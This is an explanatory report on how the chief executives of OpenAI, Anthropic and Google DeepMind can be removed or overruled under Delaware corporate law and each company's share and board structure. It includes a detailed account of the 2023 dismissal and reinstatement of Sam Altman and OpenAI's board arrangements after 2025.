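# Checks on Chief Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

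## How a chief executive can be removed or overruled

A chief executive, the most senior manager of a company, picks the other managers, sets their priorities and, at an artificial intelligence company, often makes the final decision on when to release a new model to the public. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's laboratory, which makes Gemini) are among the leading developers of such models. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its chief executive until August 2026. He is now its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory as a senior vice president, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

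Ordinary company law mostly determines who can dismiss or overrule these chief executives. OpenAI's business, Anthropic and Alphabet are all incorporated in the US state of Delaware, so the same few rules apply to all three, though the companies have added different provisions to them.

### Directors, officers and shareholders

A corporation's board of directors is a small group that meets periodically and is responsible for the company as a whole. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places every corporation's business under the board's direction unless the company's certificate of incorporation, or charter, provides otherwise. The charter is the company's founding document and takes precedence over the bylaws, which are the internal rules on meetings, votes and positions.

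Directors leave daily management to officers, such as the chief executive and finance chief. The bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers serve. In practice the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, normally without having to prove misconduct. An employment contract may entitle a dismissed executive to severance pay, but it rarely prevents the dismissal.

Shareholders usually cannot dismiss a company's chief executive directly, even with a majority of the votes. *Gorman v. Salamone*, by the law firm Hodgson Russ, describes a 2015 case in which a Delaware court struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers. The court found that the bylaw would keep directors from doing one of their most important jobs. A company's charter could still explicitly give shareholders that power, but otherwise a majority owner who wants to remove the chief executive must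 go through the board.

If the board refuses to act against a chief executive, shareholders with a majority of the votes can remove any or all of the directors, with or without a reason, and elect others who will act. Directors cannot remove each other. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case in which the court threw out a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board, because it conflicted with the shareholders' right to decide on removals.

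Some companies slow this route down by splitting the directors into two or three groups and electing only one group each year. Shareholders can then remove a director early only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. A new majority owner who faces seven directors in groups of two, two and three must win two annual elections before its own people hold a majority. By then, it may be too late to affect the decision that prompted the fight.

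### Votes without money

It therefore matters who elects the directors, and they need not be the people with the most money in the company. A company can issue several classes of shares, each with its own rights to votes and profits. Suppose the founders own ten of a company's 100 shares, and each of their shares carries ten votes while every other share carries one. The founders then have a tenth of the money in the company but 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53 percent. At ten votes a share, they need just over one eleventh of the stock for a majority.

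Arrangements like this used to be unusual. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Big investors have fought the practice for years without much success, because the companies they most want to own often insist on it. Ritter also found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That may only be because founders of promising companies can demand better terms.

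A charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause, however many shares the other shareholders own. Anthropic uses both devices, each through a single share that pays its holder nothing. The Class F share belongs to a company owned by the co-founders and carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and gives it the power to elect and remove a majority of the board.

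Stock exchanges call a company "controlled" when one person, group or firm holds more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq excuses such companies from some of its rules, including the rule that most directors must be independent of management. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes Anthropic as a controlled company. This status can make a chief executive easier or harder to remove. A dissatisfied controlling shareholder can replace directors without anyone else's agreement. But if the chief executive belongs to the controlling group, a revolt by the other shareholders poses little threat.

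### Companies with a purpose, and companies with a parent

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, or PBCs. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the board's decisions ultimately serve the shareholders. A PBC's board can more easily justify dismissing a successful chief executive for endangering the public, even if the share price suffers.

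However, the law does not force a board to do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, members of the public have no claim against directors who neglect the public purpose. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance that purpose against other interests, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Many shareholders could meet the $2 million threshold at a listed company worth many billions. But such suits are hard to win, because directors meet the standard if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

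The Delaware Court of Chancery first applied these rules to directors on July 29, 2026, in a case described in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). A private PBC had raised money from two existing investors on terms that would increase their ownership from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent, and other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. The court agreed that a PBC's directors must weigh all three interests, even when they sell control of the company, but it dismissed the claims, partly because the plaintiffs had complained only about the shareholders' money and not about how the directors had balanced all three. The case did not concern a chief executive, but the same protection would presumably cover a board that kept a reckless one, provided the directors had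 informed themselves and had no personal stake in the outcome.

Anthropic drew a similar conclusion well before that ruling. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that PBC status allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it, and gives this as a reason for creating the Trust.

Another way to tie a business to a purpose is to put a nonprofit in charge of it. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it can own shares in a business and hold the right to choose that business's directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26 percent of OpenAI Group, the PBC that has housed OpenAI's business since October 2025. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Foundation nevertheless appoints all of the Group's directors and can remove any of them. The people who run a nonprofit often choose each other. In *Anthropic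 Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's lawyers, liken it to a hospital board whose serving members pick their successors. Nobody can buy their way onto a body of this kind, and shareholders cannot vote its members out in the ordinary way.

Google DeepMind's position is simpler. A wholly owned subsidiary has a single shareholder, its parent, which elects and removes all the directors. The head of a subsidiary is in much the same position as the head of a department. The parent's chief executive can promote, move or replace them, unless the parent has given up some of its power by contract. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced the August changes at the laboratory. Sundar Pichai is the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, and a change of this sort doesn't need a vote of Alphabet's shareholders.

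### One board, three different votes

Removing a chief executive can mean dismissing them as an officer or removing them from the board. Both differ from overruling one of their decisions, which leaves them in the job.

Tern has seven directors, including its chief executive, Ines Moss. A charity elects four of them through a special share it owns, which pays no dividends. The ordinary shareholders elect the other three, including Moss, who owns 60 percent of the ordinary shares.

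Dismissing Moss as chief executive requires a board vote. If all seven directors attend, four votes are enough. The legal minimum is three, because a valid meeting needs only four directors and a majority of those present decides. Tern's charter or bylaws could set a higher requirement. Delaware law also lets a charter give some directors more votes than others, so a majority of directors may not hold a majority of votes. Moss's opponents cannot avoid a meeting by acting in writing, because that requires every director's consent, including Moss's.

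If they succeed, Moss is no longer chief executive but remains a director. The other six directors cannot remove her from the board, even unanimously, and neither can the charity, because its share elects different seats. Only the ordinary shareholders can remove her without cause, and she holds 60 percent of their votes. She can therefore vote on her own successor at the next board meeting. If the ordinary shareholders' two other directors support her, she needs only one of the charity's four directors to change their mind to be reappointed.

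The charity can remove Moss only indirectly, by replacing its four directors with four others who will dismiss her. It needs no one else's agreement to do this.

Overruling Moss on a single decision, such as the launch of a product that some directors think unsafe, can take fewer votes than dismissing her. The full board could forbid the launch by the same majority that could dismiss her, but boards may also give part of their authority to a committee. If Tern has a safety committee of three directors with power over launches, two of them make a quorum and can stop the product if they agree. Shareholders elect directors and approve certain large steps, such as most mergers, but they do not normally decide what the company sells.

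A veto of this kind is easier to win than a dismissal but less durable, because Moss still runs the company and can come back a month later with a revised plan. If the committee exists only because the board voted to create it, the board can usually vote to abolish it. The directors also have to know about the launch before they can block it. Delaware law sensibly protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, but this means that much of what a board knows about its chief executive's plans may come from the chief executive.

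### Formal power and effective power

The powers at Tern are all formal, meaning that a charter, contract, share class or law gives them to a named person or body. Effective power is the ability to use a formal power and have the result last, given how staff, investors and partners respond. If Tern's engineers threatened to leave with Moss, and its lenders threatened to follow, the four directors who dismissed her might reinstate her within the week, even though no rule had changed. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and agreed in principle to his return four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors.

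Any claim that somebody can stop a chief executive therefore comes down to four questions:

1. Who holds the power?
2. What vote does it take?
3. Has anyone tested it?
4. Did the result last?

Charters, filings and statutes usually contain the answers to the first two questions. Answering the others requires a strict reading of the record of events. A check counts as tested only if someone has used it, or tried to, against the chief executive's wishes. A chief executive's voluntary departure does not count, and neither does a board's approval of something the chief executive proposed.

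By that standard many checks will turn out to be untested, though not necessarily weak. A chief executive who expects to lose a vote may drop a plan before anyone calls a meeting, and outsiders would never hear of it. They would also hear nothing if the directors had stopped asking questions. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, says it is hard to tell how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little. A check's effective power is unknown if there is no public record of it at work.

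Today the OpenAI Foundation has authority over Altman through its power over OpenAI Group's board. Amodei answers to Anthropic's board, and the Trust can elect and remove a majority of its directors. Hassabis answers to Pichai, and both are subject to Alphabet's board and the votes of Google's founders.

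## OpenAI in November 2023: the dismissal that was reversed

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were due to leave the board. This is the best-documented attempt to remove the head of a leading AI developer, largely because OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk later sued the company, and lawyers in that case questioned most of the main participants under oath.

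### Six directors, four votes

The board had six members. Altman ran the company with Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere. *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023) lists them as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

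Sutskever and the three outsiders made up the majority. On November 16 they signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. If any one of the four had refused, the other three would have been only half of the board. Brockman chaired the board but did not know it was going to meet.

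The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, public since late 2025, records sworn testimony he gave on October 1 of that year. Sutskever said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those who remained were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The remaining directors could not agree on who should fill the empty seats. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, cites New York Times reporting that they had been fighting for over a year. According to the same reporting, researchers who later founded Anthropic had earlier tried to remove Altman by taking their case to the board. They failed and left OpenAI.

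The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, thought the fight was about the empty board seats. New directors friendly to Altman would have given him a lasting majority on the only body that could dismiss him.

The majority against Altman was also fragile. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and that at one point he supported the idea. Without her, Altman's critics would have had three votes out of five, and one new director on Altman's side would have produced a tie. This may partly explain why the board hurried in November.

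None of this required an investor's consent. Since 2019 outside investors had put money into a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns, while the nonprofit's board governed the whole organization. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, quotes Karen Brenner of New York University's business school as saying that the board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally". The nonprofit had no shareholders who could vote its directors out, and OpenAI's charter stated that its primary duty was to humanity.

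Unlike the directors of an ordinary Delaware company, OpenAI's directors could also take away Altman's seat on the board, because they chose and removed each other. This arrangement also meant that Altman's supporters could not outvote or replace the four directors, so they had to pressure the directors into giving in.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race on Friday when he joined a video call and Sutskever told him he was fired. Altman asked how he could help. The Chinese magazine article *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026) retells this scene from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news about a minute before the public did. The board also removed Brockman as chair and as a director. It expected him to stay at the company, but he quit the same day.

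Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) describes lawyers working in a room beside his bedroom and executives camped in the hallways. The Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky, the investor Ron Conway and the communications strategist Chris Lehane joined by video and phone, sometimes for hours a day. Altman said his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day.

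The board had no comparable operation. Over the weekend it discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it, but he remembered a call with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, also an Anthropic co-founder. He testified that he was very unhappy with the idea but the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended almost at once, he said, because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

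By Sunday Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, was working to bring Altman back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in the 14 hours from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked whether things looked good or bad, and she answered, "Directionally very bad." She wrote that the directors had explained their reasons to her again and wanted someone else in charge that night. They chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

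On Monday Nadella said Microsoft would hire Altman and anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI. Hundreds of employees signed a letter telling the directors to resign. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too.

With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members. After Sutskever changed his mind, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote him three to one, and nobody had the legal power to make them reverse the dismissal. On Tuesday, November 21, the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman.

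### Why the decision did not last

The employees' letter was the most visible pressure. By Monday night more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed it, according to Confino, and Field puts the final number of signatures at more than 750. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, puts the workforce at about 770. By any of these figures, more than nine in ten employees signed. They threatened to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and Brockman and resigned. They also criticized the board's handling of the dismissal, including its replacement of Murati within two days.

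Nobody knows how many of the employees who signed would have left, because the threat never had to be carried out. Altman later told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. Signing also became easier as the list grew, since anyone who held out would have been left at a nearly empty company if the others had gone.

Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. The buyers would have had little reason to pay that much for a company whose staff had left, so even an employee with no opinion of Altman had a reason to want him back. The sale went ahead after his return. There seem to be no public figures on how many signers expected to sell or how much they would have received. Sutskever, who was one of the signers, testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that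 weekend.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. Moving hundreds of specialists to a new employer would normally take months of negotiation, and many would have ended up at different companies. Nadella offered them one place to go together, under Altman. Microsoft also supplied the computing power that OpenAI's technology needed, which Confino describes as an even stronger source of leverage. There is no public evidence that Nadella threatened to withhold it, and he said that week that he planned to keep doing business with OpenAI.

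The offer also changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to the company's survival. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent. That is a defensible reading of a charter that put humanity first. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, much the same people would have kept building the same technology, with no nonprofit overseeing them.

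The board had given almost nobody a reason to take its side. On Friday it announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to do its job. Neither that announcement nor a second statement on Sunday, which referred to his "behavior and lack of transparency", gave an example.

Altman and his supporters gave their own accounts of the dismissal. Lehane described it as a coup by "effective altruists", members of a movement that seeks to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow says that Altman won investors over partly by telling them that the board had fired him for something insubstantial.

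The directors' worst mistake may have been counting on Murati to reassure the staff. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so, and did not want to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could make its decision look legitimate. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realize that her own choice would determine the outcome.

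Murati, by contrast, said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to bring Altman back. She was also under pressure. A person with knowledge of the conversation told Farrow and Marantz that Altman had let her know his allies were "finding bad things" to damage her reputation. Altman does not recall saying this.

### The terms of the return

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, took the third seat. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman returned to his work at the company, but neither had a seat on the new board. Altman and Taylor also announced an independent review of the events and a non-voting observer's seat for Microsoft in their messages to staff (*Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new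 initial board*).

The departing directors got some of what they wanted. As a condition of leaving, they had demanded an investigation into the allegations against Altman and a new board independent enough to oversee it. Altman, who had demanded their resignations, ran the company for about four months without a seat on its board.

The new board's independence is less clear. Farrow and Marantz found a text in which Altman proposed its three directors to Nadella, with himself as chief executive and Taylor in charge of the investigation. McCauley later testified that when Taylor was previously considered for a board seat, she had worried about his deference to Altman. But Sutskever said under oath that he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent.

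### Why the board acted

The participants disagree less about the reasons for the dismissal than three years of speculation would suggest. Toner testified at the Musk trial that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). According to Field, she also accused him of manipulating the board's processes, and said that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the directors' own concerns.

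Sutskever put those concerns in writing at the request of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo. His 52-page memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He sent it only to the independent directors, as a disappearing message. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". In May 2026 he told the court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

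The memo relied heavily on Murati, which was a serious weakness. She supplied most or all of its screenshots and much of the rest. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. In the memo, he suggested that the directors talk to several named colleagues, but he couldn't recall any discussion of doing so. OpenAI's lawyer, who had an interest in making the process look careless, asked why he hadn't approached these colleagues himself, and Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him.

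Murati has since confirmed part of the case under oath. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that he was not telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). But she also called her concerns "completely management related", and she had sent Altman a list of complaints about his management as early as September 2022. Altman denies being dishonest. He told Farrow and Marantz that he had been too inclined to avoid conflict, especially early in his career.

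Early press reports offered another explanation, that Sutskever thought Altman was releasing products too fast to be safe. WilmerHale, a law firm that Taylor and Summers hired in December 2023, rejected this explanation after reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people, including the former directors. According to a summary of the findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

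This is compatible with Murati's testimony if the directors cared more about whether Altman had told the truth about the model's review than about whether the model was dangerous. It is harder to reconcile with a remark that Farrow and Marantz quote from Sutskever, who told another director in 2023 that Altman should not be the one with "his finger on the button". Sutskever, at least, found it hard to separate trust in Altman from the safety of the technology.

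Both sides could find support in WilmerHale's conclusions. The firm found that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that they had acted too quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board may dismiss a chief executive whose conduct does not require it, so this finding does little to settle whether the dismissal was justified.

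OpenAI never released the full report (OODAloop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024), and the summary does not address the memo's charges individually. Outsiders therefore cannot check which allegations the lawyers examined or what they concluded about each. Based on the findings, the board endorsed Altman and Brockman unanimously, gave Altman back his seat and added three new directors.

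### Could a better-prepared board have won?

The dismissal is a poor test of whether a competent board can remove a popular chief executive, because the four directors made so many avoidable mistakes. They had about as much formal power as directors can have, but their decision lasted four days, and many people concluded that no board could do so, whatever its charter allows.

There is strong evidence that the board prepared poorly, some of it from outside the review that the new board commissioned. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal, even though he had worked with them for years. The directors had no interim chief executive who would defend the decision and no public account of their reasons, and they had not prepared their largest investor. Ordinary companies routinely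 arrange all three before dismissing a chief executive.

However, Altman's power, which the board was trying to check, made some of the mistakes hard to avoid. The board could only prepare in secret, and boards in that position usually prepare badly. Interviewing the executives named in the memo, sounding out Nadella or asking Murati for a firm commitment would each have risked alerting Altman. He had allies throughout the company, and the board had a majority of only one vote against him.

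A fuller explanation probably would not have won over the staff either. Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, and both signed the letter. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. If the two main sources of the allegations decided that Altman had to return, 700 colleagues who read the same material might well have agreed with them.

But both signed on Monday or shortly before, when a mass departure already looked likely. Friday afternoon may have mattered a great deal, because employees did not yet know what their colleagues would do. If Murati had told them then that she had raised many of the concerns herself and intended to stay, fewer might have expected the company to collapse or felt they had to leave. Toner implied much the same in her remark about the wind.

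Poor preparation probably explains why the board lost so quickly better than it explains why the board lost. A well-prepared board would also have faced the share sale, Microsoft's interest in OpenAI's researchers and Altman's standing with investors. It might still have lost, or it might have kept enough of the staff to hold out.

The clearest evidence would be a second dismissal, at a similar company, by directors who had documented their case, secured a willing successor and spoken to their main partner first. If staff and investors still forced a reversal, preparation would look much less important. Unpublished records from 2023 may also help. The times of the signatures would show whether most employees signed before or after Microsoft offered them jobs. Comparing employees who had shares to sell with recent hires who had none would show how much the money mattered. Nadella's private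 messages from that weekend might show whether he would have accepted another chief executive if the board had given him a good reason and a credible candidate.

Sutskever's deposition, the New Yorker investigation by Farrow and Marantz, and the Musk trial have made public the main allegations and much of what the directors saw, and Altman is still chief executive. That counts somewhat against the idea that staff supported him in 2023 only because they lacked the facts. But circumstances had also changed. Sutskever and Murati left in 2024, OpenAI had reached a valuation of $852 billion by the time of the trial, and its board had already endorsed Altman once after receiving WilmerHale's findings.

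## OpenAI since October 2025: the Foundation's power over the board

In 2023 the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman and take away his board seat in one meeting. The recapitalization of October 28, 2025 split that power between two boards, and Altman sits on both. The directors of OpenAI Group, the business, hire and dismiss the chief executive. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, decide who sits on the Group's board.

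The published terms give the Foundation no direct power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but it can replace Group directors who refuse to dismiss him. All nine Group directors are also among the Foundation's eleven directors, so the Foundation's board would be replacing its own members on the Group's board.

### The Foundation's special stock

The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which nobody else holds. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) so that the state would not object to the recapitalization. Under that agreement, the Foundation's board has "the sole power and authority" to appoint the Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds the stock. It can also remove them and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, can do so at any time. Only the appointment power is exclusive, although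 Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the removal power as exclusive too. Both the California agreement and the terms published by Delaware News (2025), that state's official news service, use the word "sole" only for appointments.

The Group's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove a director with a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the original plan, says that shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months, and that the Foundation alone picks the replacements. Investors could therefore remove up to three of the nine directors in a year.

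Even that would be difficult. When the recapitalization closed, Microsoft owned about 27 percent of the Group, slightly more than the Foundation's 26 percent, and current and former employees and other investors owned the rest. In March 2026 OpenAI raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that this cut the Foundation's stake to 22.3 percent if the money bought only new shares. Assuming one vote per share, investors who wanted to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes would need about 86 percent of the votes the Foundation doesn't hold. If Microsoft bought nothing in that round, it still has roughly 23 percent, so no such attempt could succeed without its votes.

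The Foundation keeps its right to appoint directors even if its stake shrinks. Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the Group's certificate authorizes 17,870,000,001 common shares and about 5.5 billion preferred shares. The single share above 17.87 billion is probably the Class N stock, in which case the Foundation chooses the whole board through one share out of more than 23 billion authorized.

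The Group cannot change these arrangements alone. It needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- amend its governance guidelines or its stated mission
- sell the company or its main assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create new shares that vote on the election of directors
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

An exception covers the Group's Class B stock (unrelated to Alphabet's), which the Group can issue to pay for acquisitions. The exception implies that these shares have some vote on directors, perhaps only on removing them.

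The Foundation can, however, give up its power. Under the California agreement, its board can consent to weaken the Class N rights after giving the attorney general 21 days' notice. Most of the board's members are also directors of the Group, whom those rights are meant to control.

### Who sits on the two boards

Only two of the six directors from November 2023, Altman and D'Angelo, are on the board today. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined in March 2024, when Altman got his seat back. Simo later left the board to become a senior OpenAI executive. Paul Nakasone and Zico Kolter joined later in 2024, and Adebayo Ogunlesi in January 2025. Summers left the board in November 2025.

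Two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The most recent arrival is Paul Christiano, who joined only the Foundation's board, in September.

| Director | Position or business interest | Foundation board | Group board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | Chair | Chair |
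| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI; invests in several of its partners | Member | Member |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer | Member | Member |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Member | Member |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Member | Member |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund | Member | Member |
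| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony executive | Member | Member |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer | Member | Member |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer | Member | Member |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Member | Observer, no vote |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; US government adviser | Member | Observer, no vote |

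Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. The California agreement bars the committee's chair from the Group's board but entitles him to attend its meetings and see the information its directors regularly receive. The agreement also required a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. The Foundation recruited Christiano for this role, so nobody had to leave the Group's board. OpenAI had earlier said that one of the Foundation's directors would "transition" to the role, which suggested that somebody would give up a Group seat.

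Christiano is a less obvious ally of management than a bank executive would be. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He then founded his own research organization. The OpenAI Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He also advises the US government's center for testing AI models, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI.

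A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The Group's own board decides which relationships disqualify a director. Only independent directors can sit on its audit, compensation and nominating committees, so Altman cannot join any of them. According to Not For Private Gain, nobody had publicly confirmed by September 2026 that these committees existed or who was on them.

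By the same group's count, six of the ten Foundation directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Such ties give directors a reason to avoid the kind of chaos that followed the last dismissal. They don't necessarily bind directors to Altman, since Vince's bank could keep buying OpenAI's software under another chief executive.

### How many votes a dismissal takes

Neither board seems to have published its current bylaws, so any count has to assume Delaware's ordinary rules.

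The simplest way to dismiss Altman is a vote of the Group's board. If all nine directors attend, dismissal takes five votes, so his opponents need five of the other eight. They would still need five if he left the room, because a majority of eight is also five. The vote would remove him as chief executive, but he would keep his seats on both boards.

Six of the Foundation's eleven directors could take away his Group seat, and Kolter and Christiano have votes there. The same six could also overcome a deadlock in the Group's boardroom. Suppose that four of the eight other Group directors want Altman gone and four want to keep him. With his own vote, he survives by five to four. But if Kolter and Christiano agree with his opponents, they can proceed as follows:

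1. The six remove Altman from the Group's board, acting as Foundation directors.
2. They appoint somebody to his seat who favors the dismissal. They cannot choose Kolter, and choosing Christiano would leave the Foundation short of its second separate director.
3. The Group's board meets again and dismisses Altman by five votes to four.
4. If the Foundation's bylaws still allow what its board did in 2023, the six can remove him from that board too.

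Kolter and Christiano can affect the outcome only when the other eight are closely divided. If three or fewer of the eight want to remove Altman, the Foundation cannot reach six votes. If five or more do, the Group's board can remove him without the Foundation's help. If only five do, the other three could still join Kolter, Christiano and Altman himself to replace Group directors and bring him back. That would work only if Altman voted in his own case, which a reasonable conflict-of-interest policy would forbid.

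Before Christiano arrived, the Foundation's board had ten directors, and a majority also took six votes. Even with Kolter's support, Altman's opponents would still have needed five of the other eight. Christiano's appointment therefore made the Foundation's board slightly more than a copy of the Group's.

### Harder and easier than in 2023

In 2023, Altman's opponents needed four of the other five directors, and the fifth was his ally Brockman. Today five of eight are enough, and none of the eight works for him. If six or more turned against him, one could change their mind and he would still be removed. Altman also took no equity in the Group, according to Transformer, so he has no shares with which to defend himself, and his only formal power over his own job is one vote on each board.

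Secrecy would be harder than in 2023, though, because a majority would take more than four directors, which means more conversations that Altman could hear about. Everyone on the boards except D'Angelo joined after the 2023 dismissal, and Altman was already a director again when six of them were recruited. None of them has the history of conflict with him that Toner and Sutskever had, but they may still be willing to dismiss him.

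The reason for dismissing a chief executive matters more than it used to. On safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, they must balance the two. If a chief executive had lied to the board about a model's safety review, the directors could dismiss him without weighing the effect on the share price. They would probably have to weigh it if he had only set his executives against each other, which was one of Sutskever's complaints in 2023. However, *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security decision.

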